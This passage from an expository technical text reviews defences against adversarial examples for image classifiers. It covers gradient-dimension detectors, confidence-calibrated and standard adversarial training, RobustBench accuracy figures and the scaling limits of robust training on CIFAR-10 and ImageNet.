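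Razmjoo and colleagues measure dimension in a different space, that of gradients. For each image, they calculate how the loss would change with the weights in the network's last layer, and add this gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images. Their detector flags the image if the set's estimated dimension changes too much. It detected 92.7% to 100% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and 85.4% to 95.3% on a set of larger photographs.

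These rates are hard to interpret. The detector accepts values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it should flag about one clean image in five. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it caught. The published algorithm also takes the image's true label as an input. The gradient for each class's weights is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. For the true class, that difference is 0.01 if the network is 99% confident and right, but at least 0.99 if it is 99% confident and wrong. The detector may therefore be responding to the misclassification, which anyone who knew the label could see directly. Most of the tests also used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

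Even an exact density model can miss adversarial examples. In the 100-cluster example, inputs lie about 0.1 from their centres, and the averaging network makes an error once an input lies slightly more than 0.1 from its centre in the attack direction. An attacker can cancel an input's displacement and replace it with one of 0.1003 in that direction, using a step of about 0.14. The result is no further from the centre than many ordinary inputs, and its density under the Gaussian model is also ordinary. A detector would have to check the attack direction specifically to find anything unusual, because ordinary inputs vary by only about 0.002 along it.

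Detection is not much easier than robust classification either. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works on images altered by up to ε can be used to classify images altered by up to ε/2. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts clean images and labels them correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to ε. To classify an image altered by up to ε/2, one can search all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that point's label. The clean original is one such point, so the search always succeeds. Any other accepted point lies within ε of the original, so its label is also correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but near-perfect detection at 8/255 would still imply that near-perfect classification at 4/255 is possible in principle,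 which is a reason to doubt claims of such detection.

### Low confidence along the attack direction

Hein and colleagues had trained networks to have low confidence on noise, far from any real image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, did something similar much closer to the data. For each training image, they search within a limit ε for the step that gives a wrong class the highest probability. They then train the network towards a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the true label is

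(1 − |δ|/ε)^10,

where |δ| is the ℓ∞ size of the step. At a tenth of the limit, the weight is 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the true class is 0.41. At half the limit, the weight is only 0.001, and the target is almost uniform. In use, the classifier rejects every input below a confidence threshold, which Stutz and colleagues set so that it keeps 99% of the clean images that it classifies correctly.

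This training is meant to put a wide band of low confidence between each image and the confident regions of other classes. The targets for different images should not conflict on CIFAR-10, because the closest pair of images with different labels that Yang and colleagues measured was 0.212 apart, far more than twice the training limit of 0.03.

An attacker now has to reach a confident error, so attacks that only cross the boundary are too weak a test. Stutz and colleagues developed attacks that maximise confidence and judged their network by the worst result from seven methods. On CIFAR-10, it was no more robust than a network given ordinary adversarial training against steps of the size used in training. It did better against larger steps and against steps measured in other ways, such as large changes to a few pixels, and it was more accurate on clean images.

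The network could reject many attacks it had not seen in training, which supports the claim that unreliable confidence near the data contributes to the problem. But the method lowers confidence wherever an attack leads, on or off the manifold, so this result does not show that low confidence begins at the edge of the data region.

### Adversarial training without a model of the data

Adversarial training does not use a model of the data region at all. As *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts, Madry and colleagues formulated it as a problem with two nested parts:

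minimise over the weights: the average of max loss(x + δ, y), with |δ| ≤ ε.

For each training image, an attack searches for the small step that causes the greatest loss. Training then changes the weights to reduce that loss. The network has to give the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of every training image, which pushes the boundary away from the data.

The second classifier in the plane shows why this helps. Its logit gap at the point (2, 0) is 6, so the ordinary loss is only 0.0025. Ordinary training never changes the weight of 60 on y. An attack of length 0.2 lowers the gap by about 12, to −6, and raises the loss to about 6. Training on the altered point therefore reduces the weight on y. If that weight reaches zero, an attack of the same length lowers the gap only to 5.4. The method works without any information about the line the data lies on.

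On photographs, adversarial training has worked better than most alternatives, though many published results for defences were too optimistic. AutoAttack combines four attacks into a standard test. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, most were over ten percentage points less robust than claimed.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary networks with 186 defended networks from RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack. The table shows averages. The last column gives the loss of accuracy on clean images, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

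| Data and limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on clean images.

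### Scaling up adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) examined how much this approach improves with larger networks and more data. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. The formulas helped them use computing power more efficiently, and their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 71.07%.

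The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and that large further gains from scale alone would need an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some perturbations within the 8/255 limit had changed these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the gap between the best network's 75% and a perfect score therefore comes from a flaw in the test, but the network is still about 15 points below people.

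The record of 75.28% came from a small change to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) sets hidden-layer values that are close to their average equal to that average, which blocks many small variations. Min and Vidal's modified activation function also suppresses small values, but does so during training. On ImageNet, MeanSparse raised the best robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison contains no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024, so progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed.

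The wider margin also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. The smooth perturbations from Kassis and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to an accuracy of 0.78%. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A classifier that had learned where each class's images lie should cope with many kinds of small change, including unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training instead moves the boundary away from the data in the directions and by the distances its attacks cover.
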